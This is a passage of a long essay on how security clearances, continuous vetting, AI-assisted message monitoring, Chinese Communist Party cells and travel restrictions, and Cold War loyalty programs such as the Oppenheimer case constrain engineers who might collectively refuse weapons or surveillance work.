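An alert can also restrict someone's job moves before anyone has decided whether it matters. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told a federal advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs. She asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve contractors' own security officers. If the guidance engineer had an unresolved alert, she might be unable to transfer away from work she objects to.

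It is hard to tell how well the system works. GAO surveyed 45 agencies and 626 contractors about the reform as a whole. About 51 percent of the agencies but 22 percent of the contractors thought it had improved their ability to manage risk when bringing in new staff. Agencies named up-to-date information about their people as the main benefit. These are opinions from organizations that run or use the system, and GAO did not test whether the checks had prevented harm.

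Most of the figures needed for such a test are missing. In 2017, GAO recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances, develop performance measures for automated checks. Several years later, GAO found that ODNI still had not assessed the program's performance. GAO's 2025 audit found that all six agencies it could analyze had inaccurate or incomplete data on how long they took to resolve alerts. Six of seven had incomplete data on how long they took to cut off access for anyone who posed an imminent threat. DCSA could not report this figure because its systems don't record it. ODNI officials told GAO that they used the data to assess progress only on speed.

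GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) shows that ODNI had not fixed the reliability problems by July 2026. The council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor," mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late. They depend on a new computer system that the Defense Department originally expected to finish in 2019, and the whole reform is now due by the end of fiscal year 2028. The council publishes the number of alerts that gave officials new information. This count is useful, but it does not measure how well the system detects spies, because the new information may only be an unreported debt.

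Record checks are a fairly remote threat to someone planning a collective refusal. They can pick up an arrest at a demonstration, but credit reports don't record petitions. Monitoring at work could reveal much more.

### Monitoring on classified networks

A separate set of rules covers what staff do on government computers. President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after Chelsea Manning had copied hundreds of thousands of files from a classified network. The order requires agencies that operate or use classified networks to run programs against insider threats, the risk that someone with authorized access will use it to do harm. Minimum standards issued in 2012 require agencies to monitor users' activity on these networks and to tell users about the monitoring. Analysts can combine the monitoring data with personnel and security files.

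Continuous vetting might show that the guidance engineer is in debt, while activity monitoring might show that she copied a thousand files the night before a trip abroad. The case for monitoring access is strong because copying on Manning's scale is unusual, whatever the person's motive. The same records would also show that she had opened documents about the missile's purpose that her task didn't require.

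Monitoring which files a person opens is different from reading what she writes to colleagues. Until recently, the cost of human readers limited how many messages an organization could read.

### The cost of reading everything

Suppose a project has 1,000 staff, each of whom writes 50 pages of email, chat and documents a day. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. At 500 tokens a page, the staff produce

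1,000 × 50 × 500 = 25 million tokens a day.

At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, an AI model could read a day's written output from about 1,000 employees, or 25 million tokens, for $50. That comes to $12,500 over 250 working days. At one minute per page, people would need about 830 hours to read one day's output, which would take 104 full-time readers. Groves could afford censors for the personal mail of Los Alamos, but few employers would hire one reader for every ten employees.

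The estimate leaves out several costs. A model that writes a report on each page costs more than one that only reads, and a classified project would have to run the model on its own secure computers. Even at ten times the assumed price, the bill would be $500 a day, or 50 cents per employee.

An inexpensive model can still be inaccurate. The 1,000 staff write 250,000 pages in a five-day week. If the model wrongly flags one innocent page in 1,000, it produces 250 false alarms a week, or about a dozen per employee over a year. As with the polygraph, the flags are more useful when the model is searching for something common. The table compares one spy who writes a single revealing page a week with 100 employees who each write five pages a week about a petition, assuming the model finds 90 percent of the relevant pages.

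| | One spy | A petition among 100 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant pages a week | 1 | 500 |
| Relevant pages flagged | 0.9 | 450 |
| Innocent pages flagged | about 250 | about 250 |
| Share of flagged pages that are relevant | 1 in 280 | nearly 2 in 3 |

One full-time reviewer, spending ten minutes on each page, could check the flags in the first case. But the reviewer would see hundreds of harmless messages for every one from the spy, and might dismiss the spy's message too. A careful spy may also write nothing revealing at work. In the second case, most of the flags are correct because people organizing a petition have to explain it to many others.

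Cheap automated reading of staff messages is therefore likely to be much better at finding a petition than at finding a spy, even if the employer bought it to find spies. Granovetter's model posed a problem for security officers because nobody can observe how ready people are to join a protest until they act. Messages would give an employer some earlier evidence about who is likely to speak first. That evidence could be poor, since people who complain often may never resign, but an employer that fears a refusal may not wait for anything better.

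### Research on machine detection

Researchers who build software to detect insider threats have trouble finding real cases to learn from. Few employees commit serious sabotage or theft, and employers rarely publish the records when it happens. Much of the research therefore relies on artificial data from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, which simulated logins, emails, web visits and file copying at an invented company. One widely used version has 1,000 employees, 70 of whom are malicious.

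That share, 7 percent, is 70 times the rate in the National Academies' polygraph example, and even that rate was probably far above the real one. If a detector caught 90 percent of the malicious employees and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, about seven out of eight people it flagged in the simulated company would be guilty. Among millions of real clearance holders, nearly all the people it flagged would be innocent. A high score on the simulated data is therefore a poor guide to how many false accusations the same software would produce in a real agency.

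The designers of artificial data also decided in advance how a malicious employee behaves, so a detector may learn to recognize their scripts rather than the far more varied conduct of real people. In one of the CERT scenarios, an employee browses job sites before stealing data. In another, a disgruntled system administrator sends an alarming message to the whole company. An engineer who objects to a weapon may also look for another job, sound unhappy and write to many colleagues at once. Software trained on those scenarios could classify her as a threat even though she has stolen nothing.

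### Employers that already analyze staff messages

CNBC reported in February 2024 that Walmart, Delta, Starbucks and other large companies were using AI software from a startup called Aware, according to Aware, to analyze employees' conversations on platforms such as Slack. Aware said its tool for tracking employee sentiment doesn't identify individuals, though a separate product can in cases such as extreme threats. An employer could use the sentiment tool to find out that a department is unhappy about a contract without learning who started the complaints.

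The best-known claim of political use of AI monitoring in government is still an allegation. In April 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to look for messages hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency replied that it was not using AI to make personnel decisions together with Musk's team, which left open whether anyone had searched employees' messages. Even if nobody had, the report may have led employees to write differently because they believed someone was reading their messages.

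### Whether people who feel watched hold back

Most of the evidence for such an effect comes from the general public. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the measure. Reading about terrorism is legal, so many of the readers who stayed away probably had nothing to hide. But interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and Penney could not observe why any particular reader stayed away. The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people also became less likely to search Google for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government.

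Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) tested speech more directly. She showed some of her 255 participants a reminder that the government monitors online activity, then asked all of them whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American airstrikes. People who had seen the reminder and thought surveillance was justified were less willing to speak when they believed others disagreed with them. The study measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

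None of these studies included cleared engineers. The effect on them could be smaller, because they agreed to monitoring when they took the job and would learn nothing new from a reminder. It could also be larger, because an engineer can lose her clearance and with it her occupation, while Wikipedia readers had little reason to expect any punishment.

Monitoring could prevent a collective refusal even if it made only one employee slightly more cautious. In Granovetter's example, a protest of 100 people fails because one of them waits for one more participant before joining. Monitoring would also worsen pluralistic ignorance, because each person who keeps quiet gives colleagues another reason to think they are alone in their objections.

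### Whether rules can keep monitoring narrow

Defenders of monitoring can reply that these harms come from reading messages, which an agency could restrict. It could log who opens or copies sensitive files, require a specific reason before anyone reads private correspondence, and let an independent auditor inspect every search. Such a system would still have a good chance of detecting a theft like Manning's. It would do little to deter staff from discussing a petition, and honest employees would have less reason to censor themselves.

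Executive Order 13587 already forbids insider threat programs from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. An engineer who reports illegal conduct to an inspector general is therefore protected, at least on paper. The order probably doesn't protect one who asks colleagues to join her in refusing a lawful project, since she isn't disclosing anything to an authorized recipient.

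Audits depend on good records, and an agency that can't say how long it takes to cut off a dangerous employee's access may also struggle to show an auditor why it searched the messages of a harmless employee. The auditor would also need the power to stop a search and protection from dismissal by the officials who ordered it. If an agency keeps its staff's correspondence for ten years and a new director relaxes the rules on searches, the agency could search all of it in a few days, including messages that people wrote when they had good reason to think nobody would read them.

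## Communist Party organizations inside Chinese technology firms

The Chinese Communist Party keeps close to workforces by setting up its own organizations inside workplaces and inviting able employees to join. The Soviet party did the same in its weapons laboratories. This method is much older than software that reads staff messages, which can find people who are organizing a refusal once they start writing to colleagues. Most large Chinese technology firms have a Party organization, but it is uncertain how much it affects their engineers. Chinese engineers in secret posts also need permission to travel abroad, and in 2026 officials reportedly began to require it of some AI staff at private companies.

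### How a company gets a party organization

The party's constitution requires any workplace with at least three full party members to form a party organization. The Company Law, which applies to private as well as state-owned firms, supports this rule. According to von Carnap's *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (2025), the law has covered party organizations since 1993, and a 2005 amendment made them mandatory.

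When a start-up that trains AI models has three Communist Party members on its staff, they form a branch, choose a secretary and report to a party committee outside the company, often that of the city district or industrial park. A branch normally splits when it grows beyond 50 members, and a company with more than 100 party members can have its own committee with several branches under it. "Party cell" is a loose English name for all of these units. Even a founder with no interest in politics can hardly avoid having a party unit in the company, because many strong students join the party at university.

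Private companies had 1.6 million party cells by 2023, according to official figures. Von Carnap reports that, on average, more than 90 percent of companies across sectors have them, and experts estimate that the share in technology is close to 100 percent. China has tens of millions of private companies, so these percentages must exclude most small ones, presumably because they have too few party members.

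By 2018 the internet company Alibaba had 200 Communist Party cells with more than 7,000 members. It reported about 66,000 employees in March of that year, so roughly one in ten belonged to the party. These figures are old, and they don't show how many of the members were engineers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, at first resisted setting up cells.

### What party members do at work

In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses and decides major questions. The party's constitution gives the committee in a private company a weaker role, which is to carry out party policy, see that the company obeys the law, and lead the trade union and the Communist Youth League.

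Much of a party cell's routine consists of meetings. Members study party documents and leaders' speeches, and the secretary reports to the party committee above it. The telecommunications company Huawei has developed software for managing and training members online. Von Carnap writes that the cells' tasks also include policing loyalty, and that some cells influence executives' decisions or help their company obtain state capital.

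An engineer who wants to join the party needs recommendations from two members. The party branch checks her background and votes, a higher party body approves the decision, and she serves a year's probation. The branch has good reason to recruit the best engineers, since colleagues listen to them. Membership can help her career. The branch can recommend her for promotion, although managers normally make that decision in a private company.

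Under the party's constitution, a member who disagrees with a party decision may put her reservations on record and take them as high as the Central Committee, but she must resolutely carry out the decision.

### How much influence the cells have

*Why PR chiefs are running Communist Party branches at China tech firms* reports that some major internet companies have put mid-ranking public relations or personnel managers in charge of their party committees. At state firms, by contrast, the party chief usually heads the company. Choosing a public relations manager suggests that a company sees the committee mainly as a way to stay on good terms with officials. A personnel manager probably has little say over which products the company builds either, but she may hear which employees have been complaining, and she can influence promotions and dismissals. Those matter more to an engineer who has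 objections than the company's strategy does.

Company charters also suggest that the party's formal role in private firms is limited. The legal scholars Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt studied listed companies and found clauses on the party's role far more often in the charters of state-owned firms than private ones. But a private firm without such a clause may still do what officials want, because they can pressure it in other ways.

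Johnson (2023), in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, argues that this pressure has gone so far that Chinese firms are no longer private "in any meaningful sense of the word." In his view, the main lever is the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the party body that investigates corruption and disloyalty. One of his examples is Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, who criticized regulators in an October 2020 speech. Days later, the authorities suspended the stock market launch of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate.

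Von Carnap adds that Ma then disappeared from public view for three months. In 2018 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published a letter of self-criticism that pledged loyalty to socialist values. Regulators held 11,159 formal interviews with companies in 2024, up from 8,608 in 2022. State bodies also hold "golden shares," small stakes with special rights, in subsidiaries of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

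All this is strong evidence that the party can discipline owners and executives, but the evidence that party cells affect how companies behave is weaker. Johnson acknowledges that nobody can independently verify his sources. He finds that companies with party organizations behave in ways that serve the party-state, but fear of regulators could produce the same behavior. If nearly every large technology company has a party organization, there are hardly any similar companies without one for comparison.

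The distinction may matter less to an engineer than to an investor. If officials can make a chief executive accept a surveillance contract, they don't need a party cell to give orders to the staff. The engineer's manager assigns her the work, and she risks her job if she refuses, as she would in most countries.

### What a cell means for someone who objects

Clearance decisions keep people out of a project or remove them from it, whereas a party cell recruits people who already work there and rewards some of them. The cell also leaves staff much less room to organize independently. It leads the company's trade union, and Chinese law doesn't allow a rival union outside the official federation. An engineer with a complaint can take it to the party secretary or the union, but neither is likely to help her organize a refusal.

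The presence of party members may also make it riskier for objectors to find one another. Suppose one employee in ten is a member, as at Alibaba in 2018, and an engineer asks randomly chosen colleagues whether they would refuse to work on a surveillance system. The chance that at least one of *k* colleagues is a party member is

1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>,

which gives 65 percent for ten colleagues and 88 percent for twenty.

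Most of those members might keep her secret, since people often join the party for their careers and some may share her doubts. If only one member in ten would report her, the chance that a group of twenty colleagues includes such a member is about 18 percent. But she can't tell which members would report her, so she may avoid all of them. Colleagues outside the party may report her too.

Members also have more to lose by refusing. The party can discipline or expel them, and the discipline commission that worries executives has authority over them too. The engineers a cell recruits for their standing among colleagues might otherwise be well placed to lead a protest.

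Chinese programmers have nevertheless organized outside these structures. In 2019 many thousands of people supported 996.ICU, a protest against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. They used GitHub, an American code-sharing site that allows pseudonyms. They objected to the hours, though, and did not refuse to build anything.

The numbers of cells and members don't show whether engineers have tried to refuse a project together, or whether a cell has ever stopped them. The cases of Ma and Zhang don't show this either, because both men ran their companies. A lack of visible refusals could mean that the cells are effective, that most engineers are content with their work, or that censors suppress news of disputes.

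### Staff who handle state secrets

The closest Chinese counterpart to a security clearance is a legal status for people whose jobs involve state secrets. China revised its Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024, and Xinhua published the text as *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024). The State Council, China's cabinet, added details in its implementing regulations, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), which took effect that September.

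In China, a company that develops weapons needs an official secrecy qualification, and its staff on secret work must normally be Chinese citizens. Before an engineer starts a job designing guidance software, for example, the personnel department checks her background, and her former employers and schools must cooperate. If she fails the check, she cannot have the job.

| | American clearance | Chinese secret post |
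|---|---|---|
| Grades of staff | Confidential, Secret, Top Secret | General, important, core |
| Who checks the applicant | Usually DCSA, a government agency | The employer's personnel department, with help from police or state security if necessary |
| Who admits her to a secret beyond her assigned access | The person who holds the information | The head of the organization or someone the head appoints |
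| Private travel abroad | She must report it, and some agencies require approval | She needs approval |
| After she leaves | She must keep the secrets | She must keep the secrets, and for a time faces limits on new jobs and travel |

The law also requires staff in secret posts to have "good political quality," a term it doesn't define. Unlike the American guidelines, this wording would probably let an employer reject the engineer just for having publicly criticized the government's use of surveillance.

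Secrecy rules also make it harder for an engineer with access to secret material to resign. When she leaves, her employer takes back the material, cancels her access and decides how long her restrictions will last, since the regulations set no minimum or maximum. If she leaves without authorization, the employer must report her to the secrecy authorities, which can take unspecified measures against her. Twenty engineers who walked out together would therefore risk these measures as well as their jobs, even if none of them had disclosed anything. The law promises compensation to staff whose rights suffer because of secrecy rules, but those who left without permission may have trouble claiming it.

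Other provisions make it harder to discuss a refusal. The law bans any mention of state secrets in private conversations and correspondence, and the regulations reward people who promptly report leaks. An engineer could tell a friend that she was unhappy at work, but she would break the law if her explanation revealed a state secret.

These rules apply to secret posts, so a programmer who improves Alibaba's shopping app is normally free of them.

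### Travel restrictions on AI staff

Officials have recently begun to restrict travel by AI staff at private companies as well. In March 2025 they reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States because they worried about data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval for any trip abroad. Previously, some engineers had to report their trips but did not need permission. The Straits Times carried the report as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. It is unclear how many people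 the restrictions cover, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that employers are asking researchers to hand over their passports. This claim is less certain, since The Straits Times report mentions passports only at state-owned firms.

China has long limited travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) describes the focus on AI and the extension to private companies as new. In April 2026 the government demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. It also barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

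According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), Bloomberg reported in late September that the restrictions now covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who needed approval even for short trips. This report also relied on unnamed sources.

A new border regulation took effect on 15 September 2026, but it doesn't seem to be the basis for these approvals. *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), translated by Sinocism, allows officials to bar citizens from leaving the country if those citizens break rules on exporting technology in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no time limit on the ban. Officials must normally give the person written reasons, but may withhold them if notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

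Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, conclude that officials can impose a ban only for an actual violation, not solely because of a person's occupation or employer. They also find no new general requirement for exit approval. They still advise AI researchers to be careful and recommend a legal review before an employee joins a competitor abroad.

Critics doubt that the wording will restrain officials. In ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warns that the term "national security" is now so broad that people could lose even the promised procedural protections. The immigration administration says the rules won't affect normal travel, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026). Chong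 Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders won't know how China uses the rules until it has applied them, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports.

Needing approval to travel makes it harder for an engineer to refuse work she objects to. Without that requirement, a researcher who disliked her company's military contracts could resign and look for a job in Singapore. If officials won't let her leave China, she can probably still move to another Chinese company, but it may do similar work. Travel limits also keep specialists available to other Chinese employers, which makes it easier to replace people who quit.

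The Straits Times warns that the policy could also drive engineers with global ambitions abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough for officials to restrict. Nusca reports that Damien Ma, the director of the research center Carnegie China, said of retaining talent that "carrots are more important than sticks." The people officials most want to keep in China are probably also the hardest for their projects to replace. They would have considerable leverage if they refused together, but they also have the most reason to expect state surveillance.

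## Loyalty programs and the revocation of clearances

An American engineer who leaves a secret project doesn't need official permission to go abroad, but she can lose the clearance her occupation depends on. If the government revokes it while she is still employed, her company can't assign her to classified work and may have no other work for her. Other defense contractors can't assign her to classified work either, and she may be unable to tell a civilian employer what she did for the past ten years. Officials can end her career this way without accusing her of a crime. They don't have to do it often, because colleagues who see it happen to one person can see that they might lose their own careers too.

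The American government used this kind of threat most widely in the decade after 1947, when it screened millions of its employees for loyalty.

### Truman's loyalty boards

President Harry Truman created the loyalty program on 21 March 1947. *Executive Order 9835* (Truman Library) required a loyalty investigation of everyone entering the civilian service and made each department head responsible for removing disloyal employees. Departments had to send the FBI all their employees' names to check against its records. For applicants, investigators also consulted police files, schools, former employers and the files of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which investigated suspected communists.

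Suppose the FBI's check found that a chemist at a government laboratory had once belonged to a suspect organization. Her department would send her written charges and offer her a hearing before a loyalty board of at least three people from the department. She could bring a lawyer and witnesses. If the board recommended dismissal, she could appeal to the head of the department and then to a central Loyalty Review Board, whose opinion was only advisory. The department could suspend her in the meantime.

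The chemist might never learn who had accused her. The charges needed to be only as specific as "security considerations permit," and investigators could withhold an informant's name even from the department judging the case. To do so, they had to give the department enough information to evaluate the informant and state in writing that the secrecy was essential. If a jealous coworker had invented the story, she couldn't question him about it.

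The order also counted "sympathetic association" with any group that the Attorney General had designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. *Prelude to McCarthyism* (Goldstein, 2006) dates the list's publication to December 1947. The list eventually named almost 300 organizations, none of which received notice, a hearing or specific charges, according to History News Network's *The Attorney General's List of Subversive Organizations*. Employees couldn't protect themselves by checking the list, because the Attorney General might later add a group they had already joined. Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* notes that past involvement in protests or strikes could also lead to an investigation.

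At first, a board needed reasonable grounds to believe that an employee was disloyal before she could be dismissed. Truman (1951), in *Executive Order 10241*, lowered the standard to "a reasonable doubt" about her loyalty. This in effect shifted the burden of proof to the employee, according to the encyclopedia article *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*. If a board thought a chemist was probably loyal but saw a one-in-five chance that she was not, she should have kept her job under the first standard but could easily have lost it under the second.

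### Eisenhower's broader test

Two years later, *Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953) required employees to be "reliable, trustworthy, of good conduct and character" as well as loyal. A department could now dismiss someone as a security risk without suggesting that she sympathized with communism. The order required a deeper investigation if a person's employment might not be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security" (ODNI, *EO 10450*). Today's adjudicative guidelines still use nearly the same phrase.

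According to DocsTeach's *Executive Order*, department heads had to dismiss a suspended employee whenever they judged it "necessary or advisable" for national security. The order also restricted rehiring, so one department's decision could keep the employee from working in much of the government.

Most weapons scientists worked for the universities and companies that ran the laboratories, not the federal government. vLex's *Loyalty-Security Programs* explains that the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, had separate programs for contractors' staff.

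### How many people the programs removed

The published counts cover different periods and define their categories differently. Time's *The Administration* relays an early progress report by Attorney General Tom Clark, and the Truman Library gives totals for 1947 to 1956. Bunk's *What Happened the Last Time a President Purged the Bureaucracy* covers the first months of Eisenhower's program. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program* gives a later Civil Service Commission count.

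| Source | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Early in Truman's program | 2,110,521 found loyal; 6,344 investigated further; 883 resigned before a hearing; 59 judged disloyal |
| Truman Library | 1947–1956 | More than 5 million screened; about 12,000 resigned; about 2,700 dismissed |
| Bunk | Four months after Order 10450 | 1,456 fired |
| Today in Civil Liberties History | Before November 1955 | 8,008 "security risks" separated, 5,912 of them for reasons unrelated to loyalty |

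The last figure is about three times the library's total for dismissals, presumably because "separated" includes people who resigned or were let go for ordinary reasons such as drinking. According to Bunk, none of the 1,456 turned out to be a spy, and many lost their jobs simply for being gay.

The average employee was in little danger, since departments dismissed only about one person in 1,850 on the library's totals. The risk was far greater for anyone with a case against them. In Clark's report, 883 people had resigned rather than face a hearing, and boards had acted on another 1,092 cases, finding against 59 employees. Nearly half of these 1,975 people had left or faced dismissal. Of those who stayed for a decision, boards judged only about 5 percent disloyal. Some of those who resigned may have had more to hide, but boards would probably have cleared many of them.

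Employees who wanted to avoid being investigated had good reason to stay out of political organizations and away from colleagues under suspicion, but someone organizing a joint refusal cannot avoid either.

### Edward Condon and Qian Xuesen

Employees who had been cleared could still come under suspicion. Edward Condon, a physicist who had left Los Alamos in protest against its secrecy, became director of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, in 1945. In March 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security." A loyalty board at the Commerce Department had just cleared him, and the AEC also cleared him that summer. The committee relied mainly on his acquaintances and had no proof that he had betrayed anything.

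Condon left the government in 1951 to direct research at the glassmaker Corning, where he needed a clearance for military work. A security board approved it in July 1954, but the Navy secretary suspended it that October. Condon stopped seeking clearance and left his post. Several favorable decisions had not protected him, because the question could be reopened with each new job or official.

The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the American military during World War II. In 1950 the government revoked his clearance because the FBI believed that gatherings he had attended in Pasadena in the 1930s were Communist Party meetings. Qian denied that he had ever been a party member, but he never got a favorable decision.

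Unable to continue his research, he prepared to leave for China. Officials stopped him, searched his papers and detained him for about two weeks. The immigration authorities then ordered his deportation as a communist, but the government kept him in the country because of what he knew. It finally let him leave in 1955, during talks with China about American prisoners. The next year he took charge of China's new missile research academy. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had dealt with his case, later called the government's handling of it the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

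Neither man had refused to work. Both cases show that revoking a clearance can deprive the government of a specialist it needs, and in Qian's case the revocation led to his working for a rival.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, was the most prominent scientist to lose a clearance. After the war he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists who advised the AEC. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than those dropped on Japan, but Truman decided to go ahead.

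In November 1953 a former congressional aide, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The AEC suspended his clearance the following month. Oppenheimer asked for a hearing, and a three-member board chaired by Gordon Gray held it from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The board found him loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance.

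Of the reasons given by Gray and Thomas Morgan, who formed the majority, the most controversial was that Oppenheimer's conduct over the hydrogen bomb was "sufficiently disturbing to raise a doubt," as Time's *The Atom* reported. They worried that he had gone beyond technical advice and used his influence on matters of military strategy, and they criticized his lack of enthusiasm for the bomb once Truman had approved it. In a dissent, the chemist Ward Evans wrote that Oppenheimer had not hindered the bomb's development. Oppenheimer's lawyers asked whether a loyal scientist who advises the government now "does so at his peril," according to Time.

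The majority, Gray and Morgan, also held Oppenheimer's loyalty to colleagues against him. He had testified that he was prepared to support Condon in Condon's loyalty investigation, even though Condon had once attacked him severely in a letter. Gray and Morgan called loyalty to friends noble, but thought Oppenheimer had placed it above his obligations to the security system.

The case then went to the AEC's five commissioners. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) announced on 29 June that they had voted four to one to deny Oppenheimer access. Lewis Strauss, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell signed the majority opinion, which relied on defects of "character" and imprudent "associations" and did not find him disloyal. They gave six examples of dishonesty. The most serious dated from 1943, when he told a security officer a detailed story about a Soviet attempt to get information through an acquaintance,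 Haakon Chevalier. He now admitted that the story was a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies." The commissioners also objected that he had met Chevalier again in Paris in December 1953.

The Atomic Energy Commission claimed in its opinion that neither the commissioners nor the Gray Board attached importance to Oppenheimer's position in the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb. That is hard to reconcile with the Gray Board's doubts about his conduct over the bomb. One of the six examples the commissioners cited against him also came from that debate. Oppenheimer had described his advisory committee as "surprisingly unanimous" without mentioning a letter in which an absent member, Glenn Seaborg, said he reluctantly could not oppose the program. The charge concerned Oppenheimer's honesty, but the commissioners found it by searching the record of advice they said was irrelevant.

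Thomas Murray cast the fourth vote against Oppenheimer, but he defended the right to object more firmly than the majority did. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Murray (1954) argued that sincere moral opposition to a policy does not necessarily make someone a security risk, and that the government can't command a citizen's enthusiasm. But he defined loyalty for people in secret work as obedience to the security rules, and concluded that Oppenheimer was disloyal because he had broken them.

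Murray wrote that the government may not punish "dissent in thought and utterance" but may punish "disobedience in action or omission." This distinction would help an engineer who criticizes a weapon more than one who refuses to build it, because a refusal to work is an omission. He also thought scientists had a duty to cooperate with security officers, which presumably included answering questions about one another.

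Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the commission, voted to restore Oppenheimer's clearance. He found that years of surveillance had produced no sign that Oppenheimer had ever revealed a secret.

The commissioners thought Oppenheimer had received "a just hearing." In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated their decision because the AEC had broken its own rules. The FBI had listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and the lawyers could not see some of the evidence. Granholm also found signs that AEC leaders had wanted to discredit him in the debate over nuclear policy. She did not decide whether he should have kept his clearance.

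### Whether the programs silenced scientists

Scientists protested openly at the time. The Gray Board had complained about groups of them "moving in a body to the defense of one of their number," in a passage that *Physics Today* reprinted in July 1954. Hans Bethe, the president of the American Physical Society, released a statement on behalf of its council, warning that advisers who fear punishment may offer advice that is "politically safe rather than technically valid." Most of the scientific staff at Los Alamos also supported Oppenheimer publicly.

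Speaking up together seems to have been safer than one might expect for staff who met many of the conditions for a veto. They knew what they were building, could find one another, and mostly agreed. But they protested in words and went on designing weapons, and the Atomic Energy Commission ruled against Oppenheimer anyway. Others expected suspicion to spread. The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter quoted its University of Illinois chapter's fear that physicists might soon face charges simply for having associated with Oppenheimer.

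The historian Jessica Wang argues in *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) that loyalty programs damaged individual careers and also narrowed what scientists as a group were willing to demand. As investigations multiplied, the scientists' organizations that had fought the May-Johnson bill turned from public campaigns to private talks with officials and to defending members case by case. They often argued for fairer procedures without challenging the government's right to judge political beliefs.

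The chemist Linus Pauling's campaign against nuclear tests is the best evidence on the other side. In 1957 Pauling, the biologist Barry Commoner and Condon drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop testing, and about 2,000 American scientists signed it within weeks. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a version signed by more than 9,000 scientists worldwide. The State Department had earlier denied him a passport, and in 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of people who had helped collect signatures. Pauling refused and was not punished.

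The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused their nuclear tests later in 1958 and banned all but underground tests in 1963. Pauling's petition probably contributed, though the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout also put pressure on governments.

Pauling's success is only limited evidence against Wang's argument. Her evidence is mainly from the late 1940s and early 1950s, while his petition came after the worst of the loyalty investigations. Most of his signers were also probably university scientists who did not need a clearance. A biologist who signed risked losing a grant or a passport, but a bomb designer might have lost his occupation, as some of Szilard's petitioners reportedly had. The programs could therefore have quieted people inside the laboratories while leaving a large protest possible outside them. People outside could help turn the public against testing,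 but they could not protest by refusing to do weapons work, because they did none.

### What a cleared employee can appeal today

The Supreme Court limited the use of secret informants in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene, an aeronautical engineer at a defense contractor, had lost his clearance over reports from people he couldn't question. The Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorized this procedure. Eisenhower responded with a 1960 order giving contractors' staff a right to cross-examine informants, with exceptions for some confidential sources.

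Courts still rarely question a decision to deny or revoke a clearance, mainly because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record and a past drinking problem. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could review whether the Navy had followed the required procedures and whether Egan could have transferred to a job that needed no clearance, but not whether he deserved a clearance. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting who might endanger secrets is a matter for the executive branch unless Congress provides otherwise.

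A few months later, in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Court allowed a former CIA employee to pursue constitutional claims over his dismissal. Lower courts have disagreed about how far the ruling helps people who lose a clearance.

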